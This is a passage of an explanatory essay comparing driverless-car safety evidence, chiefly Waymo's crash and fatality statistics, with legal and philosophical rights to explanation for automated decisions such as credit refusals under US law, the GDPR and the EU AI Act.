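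These objections make the exact figure of 82% doubtful, but only much larger errors would remove the advantage. Understanding AI's review of 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 also supports the advantage. Another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and the fault was mixed or unclear in only four.

None of this applies to other companies. Zoox and Tesla have much smaller services, and Tesla redacts the descriptions in its crash reports. Apollo Go, a large Chinese operator, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

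### How many miles would show that deaths are rarer?

Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. Because deaths are rare, a driverless fleet can drive a long way without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is:

chance of no deaths = e^(−r × n)

This falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. After n miles with no deaths, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The American rate has recently been between about 1.1 and 1.3 per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet is no worse takes roughly 230 to 275 million miles without a death. Each death raises the requirement:

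| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.25 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 240 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 380 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 504 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 620 million |

When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the impact threw him in front of another car.

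Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles, with two deaths. From these figures, Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated a higher death rate than the average American driver's. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper reached the opposite conclusion, estimating that fatal crashes were at least 3.2 times less likely with Waymo. Two deaths in that distance can't establish either claim, because they are compatible with any true rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles. Raifman agreed that Waymo hadn't driven far enough for a clear answer.

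By June 2026 the mileage had more than doubled. If there were no further deaths by then, the upper bound was 2.3 per 100 million miles, still well above 1.25. But 1.25 may be the wrong comparison, because it counts each death once even when two cars were involved in the crash. IIHS found that human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. Waymo's upper bound would still be slightly above that rate, so the data would not quite show that Waymo is no worse than human drivers.

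One could instead count only the deaths that Waymo's cars caused. With none in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. A fair comparison would then also have to leave out crashes in which the human driver was blameless. A third death, in August 2026, came after the period these figures cover. A car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

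Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries. It had about three crashes involving either, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. This is good indirect evidence that its cars reduce deaths, since whatever prevents serious injuries usually prevents deaths too. The link could be weaker for robotaxis if, as Liu suspects, their passengers are less likely to wear seat belts. Koopman thinks a clear comparison of deaths will take about two billion miles of driving. Average drivers would cause about 25 deaths over that distance, which is enough to detect a large improvement.

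### What the averages leave out

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, which American drivers must not do while children are getting on or off. The company issued a voluntary recall in December 2025. Passing a bus only appears in crash statistics if the car hits someone, so Waymo's injury rate could stay low while its cars kept breaking a rule that protects children.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, which it believes a human driver couldn't have matched. But it was drop-off time and the car was 40 feet outside a 15 mph zone, so a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

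Other failures cause delays rather than collisions. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. A delay like that could lead to a death, but companies rarely have to include such incidents in federal crash reports.

Stopping is usually the safest response when a driverless car's software can't interpret a situation, but it also caused most of the mistakes that Understanding AI found. When a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, the car braked, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Moving could have been worse. In 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a woman trapped underneath it. The software needs to detect what is under the wheels to select the safer response.

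Waymo's comparison doesn't cover freeways, where the company had its most serious regulatory trouble of 2026. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year. The company said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, Fortune reported that month.

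A regulator that waited for injuries would have had no reason to act. Road workers depend on drivers to respect closures, and a car that enters one at freeway speed may kill several people the first time it hits anyone.

### Why one fault affects every car

Human drivers make mistakes largely independently. If one person fails to notice a school bus, other drivers are no more likely to miss the next one. But Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in one is usually present in all of them and will cause the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur.

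A large fleet also encounters rare situations often. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. A situation that occurs once every million miles would come up about 17 times a month for the fleet, but only about once in 83 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

Some faults can stop many driverless cars at once. In April 2026 Apollo Go's service appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, leaving robotaxis stationary across the city, including on freeways. Several crashes seem to have resulted. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 also stopped many Waymos at the same time. An average over millions of uneventful trips is of little use in predicting failures like these.

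Because the cars share software, a company can also correct a fault in all of them with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers. But an update can introduce a new fault. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might have caused the school bus problem. Waymo didn't address that directly, but said it tests and reviews every major update before release.

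Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, so that an old version's good record isn't counted as evidence that a new one is safe. Waymo combines data from all versions because smaller samples give less certain results. A reset would leave almost no evidence about deaths, but there would still be enough data on injuries to detect within weeks a new version that was as bad as human drivers. In a month of 17 million miles, the human benchmark rate would produce about 64 injury crashes, compared with 11 at Waymo's average rate.

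### How safe is safe enough?

The lowest standard in serious use is the average human driver. If a robotaxi is safer than the driving it replaces, fewer people get hurt. But the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below that average doesn't by itself make a service "safe".

Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 40% of the crashes. Everyone else then has a crash rate one-third below the average. A robotaxi with a crash rate 20% below the average would protect a drunk driver who took a ride home, but it would put a careful driver who switched to it in more danger.

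The second standard is therefore a careful and competent driver, which British and UN approval rules also use. It is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo instead simulates an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, but they test the relevant question more directly than a comparison with all drivers does.

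Some people want driverless cars to be far better than even a careful driver, partly because the cars make mistakes that people find inexcusable. Liu said that about 95% of the cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for humans. Someone hurt because a car drove into a clearly marked closure could reasonably complain that almost any driver would have stopped, even if the fleet had prevented a hundred other injuries. Requiring a wide margin also allows for errors in the benchmark and for faults that haven't appeared yet.

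The argument against a very high safety standard is that people die in crashes while the cars are being improved to meet it. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that society expects these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

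Human drivers kill about 40,000 Americans a year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over a ten-year wait for better cars. Cars that were 90% safer would save 3,600 a year. If an early release caused a scandal that delayed those better cars by 15 months, the delay would cancel out the whole gain. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. But experience on real roads may bring the better cars sooner, which would strengthen the case for early release. The disagreement over early release therefore depends heavily on which effect is larger.

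The argument also assumes that we would know the early cars were safer. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 20 billion miles of driving, or nearly a century at Waymo's pace in early 2026. Critics of waiting can fairly reply that injury data arrive much faster and that Waymo's safety advantage is far larger than 10%.

Zipper objects that safer trips may not mean fewer deaths, because convenient robotaxis could increase driving. At Waymo's reported injury rate, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey adds car traffic without replacing any human driving. Zipper also thinks there are better ways to prevent road deaths. Waymo answers that cities can pursue those as well.

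Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash comparison, to argue that its cars are safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo prepares it before release and sets acceptance criteria for separate hazards. This approach suits the failures of 2025 and 2026 better than any single average, because under separate criteria good performance at junctions can't compensate for passing school buses. California's regulator also judged the risks separately. It closed the freeways to Waymo but let the cars continue on surface streets, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reported.

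## How are loan decisions explained and reviewed, and what carries over?

American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. European law gives applicants a right to an explanation and to human review if a machine decided alone. These rights are useful to applicants mainly because a lender can still reverse its decision. People hurt by a driverless car could also benefit from specific reasons, access to data and a way to challenge the company, but nobody can review the car's manoeuvre before it takes effect.

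### The score and the cutoff

A credit score is an estimate of how likely someone is to repay. A lender, or a credit agency working for it, calculates the score from data such as missed payments, the age of the person's accounts and how much of their card limits they use. A traditional scorecard adds up points for each item, while newer models use machine learning to find more complicated patterns. The lender approves applicants whose scores reach a cutoff and refuses the rest.

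The cutoff depends on what each kind of mistake costs the lender. Suppose it earns £300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £2,700 on a default. If p is the probability of default:

expected profit = 300 × (1 − p) − 2,700 × p

The profit is zero when p is 10%, so if one in ten borrowers with a score of 620 defaults, the lender refuses everyone below 620. A higher cutoff would prevent more defaults but turn away more people who would have repaid. A carmaker faces a similar choice when it decides how likely it must be that a pedestrian is present before the car brakes. But a lender loses its own money when it approves someone who defaults, while a car that fails to brake can injure someone else.

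A lender may refuse an applicant who would have repaid. If the odds of repayment halve with every 20-point drop in credit score, about 69% of people who score 580 would repay. The lender refuses them all because it would lose money on them as a group. Even a perfect explanation of the refusal can only show why the lender put someone in that group.

Many lenders make these decisions with no human involvement. The preamble to the EU's data protection law uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a fully automated decision. An employee often looks at the case only if the applicant asks, so people who don't know they can ask, or who give up, never get a human review. A right to review on request can therefore leave most decisions unreviewed, although borrowers may appeal more often than UnitedHealth's policyholders reportedly did.

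### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require an American lender that refuses credit to state the specific, principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to meet the lender's internal standards or to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders usually choose up to four reasons from a standard list, such as card balances too high compared with the credit limits.

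The Act is an anti-discrimination law, and the duty to give reasons helps enforce it. A lender that must give reasons will find it harder to hide a refusal based on race or sex. The reasons can also reveal a mistake in the applicant's credit record.

Machine learning makes the duty harder to meet, because a model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways its own developers can't easily describe. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they relied on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this applied even when the lender itself could not accurately identify the reasons. In effect, such a lender could not use its model to refuse people. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on the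 regulator's sample form, whether or not it is the real one.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but does not appear to have reissued either circular. The NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), from an American consumer-law centre, points out that the notice does not dispute what the documents said.

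Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. But the regulator no longer explicitly warns them that using a complex model is no excuse for failing to do so. In the same notice, the bureau said it was cutting its enforcement back to what the law requires. It argued that other federal agencies and the states already do much of the same work, so applicants will depend more on them.

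### Article 22 and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than credit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

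A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must include suitable safeguards. Article 22 doesn't require the lender to have an employee check each refusal before sending it. An employee who reviews a contested refusal will face the same limits as other human reviewers.

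Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR also contained a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. The binding text, in Article 15, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". That could mean a general description of how a scoring system works or an account of why one person got a particular score.

### Two judgments on credit scores

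The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted both articles in favour of applicants. In a 2023 case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. Otherwise an agency could say it had only calculated a number, while the lender could say its own staff had made the decision.

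In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. But the information the agency later gave CK showed that she had very good credit. The agency added only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and said that anything more was a trade secret.

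A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated in the same way over the surrounding year.

The Court of Justice of the EU decided that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to challenge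 the decision.

The words "actually applied" mean that the law requires an explanation to be faithful to the real assessment. The agency could not satisfy the Court with an account of equal weighting if the assessment had worked differently. It had to explain the difference between the result it gave CK and the one that led to the refusal.

The Court also rejected Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The court or authority can therefore check a suspicious explanation without making the whole scoring system public.

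But the process was slow, and few people would spend more than five years on a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian court had decided in October 2019 that CK was entitled to a better explanation, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

### A counterfactual explanation, worked through

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone like CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation.

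Suppose a woman scores 580 and the lender's cutoff is 620. She has card limits of £5,000 and owes £4,000, so she is using 80% of her limits. On this scorecard, each 10-point fall in that percentage adds 15 points to her score. If she reduced her card use to 50%:

new score = 580 + (80 − 50) ÷ 10 × 15 = 625

The lender would then approve her. She would have to pay off £1,500 to get there, but she could stop at about 53%, which would take £1,350. She would also learn from the standard American reason that her balances were too high, but not how much she had to repay.

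A counterfactual can also help her find an error. If she actually owes only £2,000, she can see that the lender has the wrong figure and that correcting it would get her the loan.

But one refusal can have many true counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to give. The Vienna expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data the agency might have processed about CK. If a scoring system uses such data, it may also be true that an applicant would have got the loan if she had been ten years older or had lived elsewhere. She can't change her age, but she might have good grounds to object to its use. A lender that mentions only her card balance gives her useful advice but hides the part of the decision she would most want to challenge.

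A counterfactual also describes a past decision and doesn't guarantee the outcome of the next one. If the lender raises its cutoff to 640 before she pays off the £1,500, it will refuse her again.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that complex models can be explained well enough to protect anyone. A simple model lets a lender trace each step from the applicant's data to the decision. For a complex model, engineers approximate after the fact how it reached the decision, and the approximation may be wrong or make people trust the decision too much. Douglas would therefore limit fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret.

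The objection is weaker against counterfactuals. The lender can change one figure, run the model again and see whether the decision changes, even if nobody understands how the model works. But a complex model's decisions may change unexpectedly between the points the lender tests. It might approve the applicant at 50% card use and refuse her at 45%, which a simple scorecard like the one above would never do.

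Douglas also argues that machines should not decide alone when they predict something people can influence, such as whether they will default on a car loan. Counterfactuals partly address this concern by giving applicants a chance to change the prediction. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale object that people who challenge an algorithm usually want action rather than an explanation. The woman in the example wants a loan, and the explanation is valuable to her only if it helps her get one.

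### The AI Act and the changes to Article 22

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are made with certain high-risk AI systems and significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. As Douglas quotes it, people can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right also applies when a person makes the final decision with a machine's help. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't provide such a right, so the GDPR will usually matter more for fully automated refusals.

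The EU has been changing the AI Act's timetable. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed in May 2026 on new dates for a related duty under Article 26(11). That duty requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment had entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because that article gives individuals a right but depends on which systems count as high-risk.

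The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to allow fully automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition. The change could matter even if the conditions resemble the current exceptions, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

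The Commission also wanted to make the contract exception easier to use. A draft in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) would let a company automate a decision even if a person could have made it. A lender could then call automation "necessary" for a loan contract even if its staff could assess the application. The applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

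The member states have been more cautious about changing the prohibition. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that seemed to drop the restructuring of Article 22. In April, the Council of the EU proposed in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) to keep the prohibition but make the contract exception easier to use. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. In *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, Rijo (2026) reports that Parliament had not yet agreed its own position and had more than 1,000 amendments to consider. Negotiations can't start until Parliament agrees its position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

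### Do these rights cover a car's manoeuvre?

Article 22 probably doesn't cover a driverless car's decision to brake or swerve, even though the car acts alone and the effects can be much worse than those of a refused loan. The GDPR regulates the use of personal data. Its preamble describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case is to learn how a company used one's data. A car that brakes for a cyclist mostly uses the cyclist's position and speed, and it would treat anyone else in the same place in much the same way.

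Both of the Court's judgments concerned credit scores, so they don't settle whether Article 22 applies to driving. One argument for applying it is that the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's movements, which a car's planner does continuously, and the car's cameras may record a recognisable face. But applying it would have odd results. A passing cyclist has no contract with the company and hasn't consented to anything, so the company would need a law that authorised its cars' manoeuvres and contained suitable safeguards. A right to human intervention would also be useless in an emergency.

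Article 86 of the AI Act probably doesn't help the cyclist either. It applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring. The Act seems to leave the software that drives a car almost entirely to vehicle approval law. Under that law, companies mainly have to satisfy the authorities that approve their vehicles.

Other parts of the GDPR may still be useful after a crash. If the car's recordings identify the cyclist, the cyclist can ask for a copy under the ordinary right of access, although the company may object that the copy would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. Article 22 could also apply to a robotaxi company's other decisions. If its software closed a passenger's account for suspected fraud, that decision would be much more like a loan refusal than like braking.

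### What could a counterfactual do for an injured cyclist?

Take the earlier example of the cyclist who falls 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, which reacts after half a second and hits the cyclist at about 23 mph. With the same braking, an investigator could give three counterfactuals:

| What would have been different | Result |
|---|---|
| The car was travelling at 20 mph | It stops about 2 metres short |
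| The car reacted instantly at 30 mph | It hits the cyclist at about 8 mph |
| The cyclist fell 20 metres ahead | It stops just short |

These help work out what went wrong. Faster software would have made the injury less severe, but only a lower speed or a longer distance would have prevented the collision. An engineer who wants to prevent similar crashes should therefore look at both the car's speed near cyclists and its reaction time.

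As with the loan, the choice of counterfactual matters. A company that wanted to avoid blame could truthfully say that its car would have stopped if the cyclist had fallen farther away. But an injured cyclist needs to know what the company could have done differently, rather than what she could change herself, as a loan applicant does. Uber gave a counterfactual about its own conduct after the Tempe crash, when it told investigators how much earlier its rewritten software would have braked.

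The cyclist will also find it harder to check the answer. A loan applicant can check it by repaying the debt and applying again. Sarah Meredith could enter different ages into an online calculator to see how the liver score treated them. Testing a counterfactual about a crash usually requires rerunning the car's software on its sensor recordings, and the company controls both.

Even if the answer is correct and the company changes its software as a result, the change will mostly benefit other people.

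### What carries over

The differences between the two cases are mostly about timing and about who can act on the explanation.

| | Loan refusal | Car hits a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often seconds, but the lender could take days | About a second or less |
| Reversibility | The lender can still approve the loan | Injury may be permanent |
| Did the affected person apply or consent? | Applied, and may have consented to automation | Neither |
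| Is there a next attempt? | Yes, the applicant can reapply | Not at the same event, though the fleet will meet other cyclists |
| People affected at once | Usually one applicant or household | Possibly the cyclist, the passengers and people in other vehicles |
| Who can use the explanation | The applicant, to correct data, appeal or reapply | The cyclist, for compensation; engineers, courts and regulators, to prevent another crash |

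Mistakes in lending are sometimes harder to fix than the table suggests. Someone refused a mortgage may lose the house to another buyer before the lender corrects its mistake. Some decisions about driverless cars, such as whether to operate on icy roads, leave plenty of time for review. A company can ask cyclists about how closely its cars pass them months before it changes the software.

The duty to give specific reasons carries over well. Under Regulation B, a lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to meet its standards. A carmaker's statement that its vehicle "performed as designed" would be just as uninformative. A useful explanation would include whether the car detected the cyclist late, predicted the wrong path or was travelling too fast to stop.

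Access to data carries over too, and injured people may need it more than loan applicants do, because they can't test the system themselves. The Court's solution for trade secrets would also work here. A company could give its recordings and software to a court or regulator, which would decide what the cyclist needed to see.

The ability to challenge the company carries over from loans, but it takes a different form. A refused applicant asks the lender to reverse one decision. An injured cyclist can ask for compensation and a change to the software. Cyclists who have never been hit also have a reason to challenge the company's policy. They didn't apply for anything or agree to the risk, so it would be unfair to make them wait for an injury before they could object. To object, they need the company's statement of priorities, since there is no single decision to explain yet.

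Reviewing a decision before it takes effect does not carry over to emergencies. A lender can hold back a refusal until an employee has read the file, which only delays the applicant, but a self-driving car that waited for review before braking would hit a cyclist in its path.

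## Is an explanation owed when the machine outperforms people?

A company whose machine outperforms people still owes the public an explanation of what the machine prioritizes and evidence that it works. The company's duty to explain each decision is weaker, because some of the reasons for explaining no longer apply once nobody can change the result. Opponents of this view think thorough testing can be enough.

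### What reasons are for

The law already gives some people a right to reasons, and the moral case for such a right rests on several separate claims. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that anyone subject to a powerful institution has an interest in influencing its rules, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected, which Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy". In Washington, D.C., a scoring model helped decide which teachers to fire. The teachers could find nobody to explain their scores, so they couldn't tell whether their scores were wrong or what they should have done differently.

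Vredenburgh holds that an interest becomes a right only if it is important and under threat, if explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burden of providing them. To limit that burden, she asks institutions to state their rules and the reasons for them, tell people what generally leads to a better outcome, and provide free experts to help, rather than give a full account of each decision.

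One of her examples is Australian software that looked for welfare fraud by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the software would record her income as $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had rightly claimed benefits, and send her a demand for repayment. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge these demands without an explanation of their own case.

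This argument mainly supports a statement of priorities, though it also supports explaining a single decision when someone can still appeal. Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation to institutions that people can't avoid, but a fleet of driverless cars arguably qualifies, since cyclists don't choose which cars they share the road with. After a fatal crash, the victim can no longer plan or contest anything, but relatives can still hold the company to account, and other cyclists can still argue about its rules.

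Respect is a reason to explain a decision even when nobody can use the explanation. *What's in the Box?* (2021), a chapter on automated decisions by public authorities, describes the fear that software will turn people into "cogs in the machine" who can no longer explain their situation to another human being. This concern supports explaining the individual decision, and it still applies after a death, when the argument from self-advocacy is weaker. A surgeon with the best record in the country should still sit down with the family of a patient who died and explain what happened. Similarly, if a self-driving car kills a family's daughter, telling them that the carmaker's fleet is safer than human drivers doesn't explain why she died.

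Reasons can also expose errors. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and found that having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. This was because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. A hospital that relied on the prediction to decide who could go home would have sent away people who badly needed care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

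Discrimination is harder to see in a single decision. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after a personality test. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a parent who is a lawyer, and wouldn't know from the score alone that they had grounds to complain. American regulators therefore look for patterns, such as a group whose hiring rate is no more than 80% of the most successful group's, and then require the employer to justify its method. Finding errors and bias takes explanations of both individual decisions and overall patterns. This argument still applies when the person affected has died, because the aim is to protect the next person, but a company could satisfy it by explaining a fatal crash to investigators and telling the family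 nothing.

The last argument concerns authority. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises philosopher Seth Lazar's view that governing power must be open to public knowledge and challenge, which opaque computer systems may make impossible. A company that decides how closely thousands of cars pass cyclists has this kind of power over everyone on the road, so it owes the public a statement of its priorities whether or not anyone has died.

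Better performance does least to answer this argument, because a machine can only be better by some chosen measure. A low injury rate doesn't show whether a fleet's remaining risk is distributed fairly. Similarly, much of the dispute over the UK's liver score was about its five-year limit, and more accurate predictions could not have settled that.

### Medicine that works for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. The philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue that medicine is right to rely on treatments that trials have shown to work, even when no one can explain why.

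Plausible explanations have also done great harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that the theory was false. Beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were expected to prevent lung cancer, but researchers stopped a trial in high-risk patients early because those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates. A patient who asked for reasons would have heard convincing ones in both cases. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice".

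London wants hospitals to use a system only for the exact task it was tested on, compare it with existing care in trials on patients, and keep auditing it. By this standard, the pneumonia prediction was correct about who would die under normal treatment, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needed treatment, which is a different task.

A trial of that second task would probably have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after doctors had sent some asthmatics home. Reading the model revealed it before that could happen. But inspection can also miss errors, as it did with the liver score's error about cancer patients. This is a reason not to substitute either inspection or testing for the other.

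The comparison with lithium also conflates not knowing how a drug works with not knowing why it was chosen for a patient. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it to this patient, citing the symptoms, the diagnosis and trials on similar people. If opaque software had made the choice, that reason would be missing too. London replies that doctors' own choices are often just as opaque, because patients differ from the people in trials and doctors adjust for age or other illnesses using judgment they can't fully explain. But a patient with kidney disease can at least ask whether the doctor took it into account, and the doctor can reconsider.

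London's argument depends on evidence from trials. The eye-screening system IDx-DR went through a trial before its release, but Utah's prescription renewals didn't, and Waymo still lacks comparably strong evidence about deaths.

Some defenders of explainable systems reply that doctors may ignore or misuse software they don't understand, so a slightly less accurate system that they do understand could help more patients. This may well be true where a doctor has to act on the output, but the argument is weak when the decision is fully automated.

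### When explanations reassure falsely

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues object to the explanation methods themselves. One common method colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the software, but does not show what the software found there. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung may assume that the software found signs of pneumonia, when it could have responded to the edge of the heart or the texture of the image. Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods falsely reassure doctors about individual decisions, and would rely on rigorous testing instead.

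Other philosophers doubt the right to an explanation itself. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from an automated system, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg accept that explanations sometimes matter, but think a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

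These objections are strongest against explanations of single decisions. A carmaker can write down what it wants its cars to protect first, and outsiders can check the cars' behaviour against that, even if nobody can find those priorities by inspecting the neural network. Judging the cars by outcomes requires such a document anyway, because someone has to decide beforehand whether a fleet that injures fewer passengers but more cyclists has done well.

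The objections are also stronger when no person makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction is reasonable because a patient whose doctor has consulted an opaque program can still ask the doctor for reasons, while a program acting alone may leave the patient with no independent reasons to examine.

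### Do people explain themselves any better?

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to a standard that human reasoning doesn't meet. People often can't report what caused their decisions, and sincerely give reasons they put together afterwards. A driver usually brakes for a cyclist before thinking of any reason, then reconstructs one for the police. If society accepts such explanations from drivers, judges and doctors, it seems unfair to reject software because nobody can trace every step of its calculation.

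*What's in the Box?* reaches a similar conclusion from administrative law. If a Danish authority refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child, it must explain why the illness doesn't count as serious under the statute, but it needn't describe what happened in the caseworker's brain. The chapter would apply the same standard to software. It proposes an "administrative Turing test", under which an authority could use the software's decisions only if a person couldn't immediately tell them from human ones. The test would keep up the quality of the written decisions, but it wouldn't establish that the software had refused the parent for the reasons stated.

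Zerilli and colleagues are right that a complete account of a neural network's calculations is too much to ask and would be useless to most people, but there are good grounds for asking more of a carmaker than of a driver. Other road users know roughly what drivers see and fear, and can often guess what mistakes they will make, whereas few would expect an automated car to miss a white truck against a bright sky. A software fault can also affect a whole fleet. And explanations of software are easier to test, because engineers can rerun the software on a recording altered to put a cyclist a metre further left, which is impossible with a driver.

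These differences justify extra duties for the company, but they don't show that people should remain exposed to more dangerous human drivers because those drivers can give a better explanation afterwards.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

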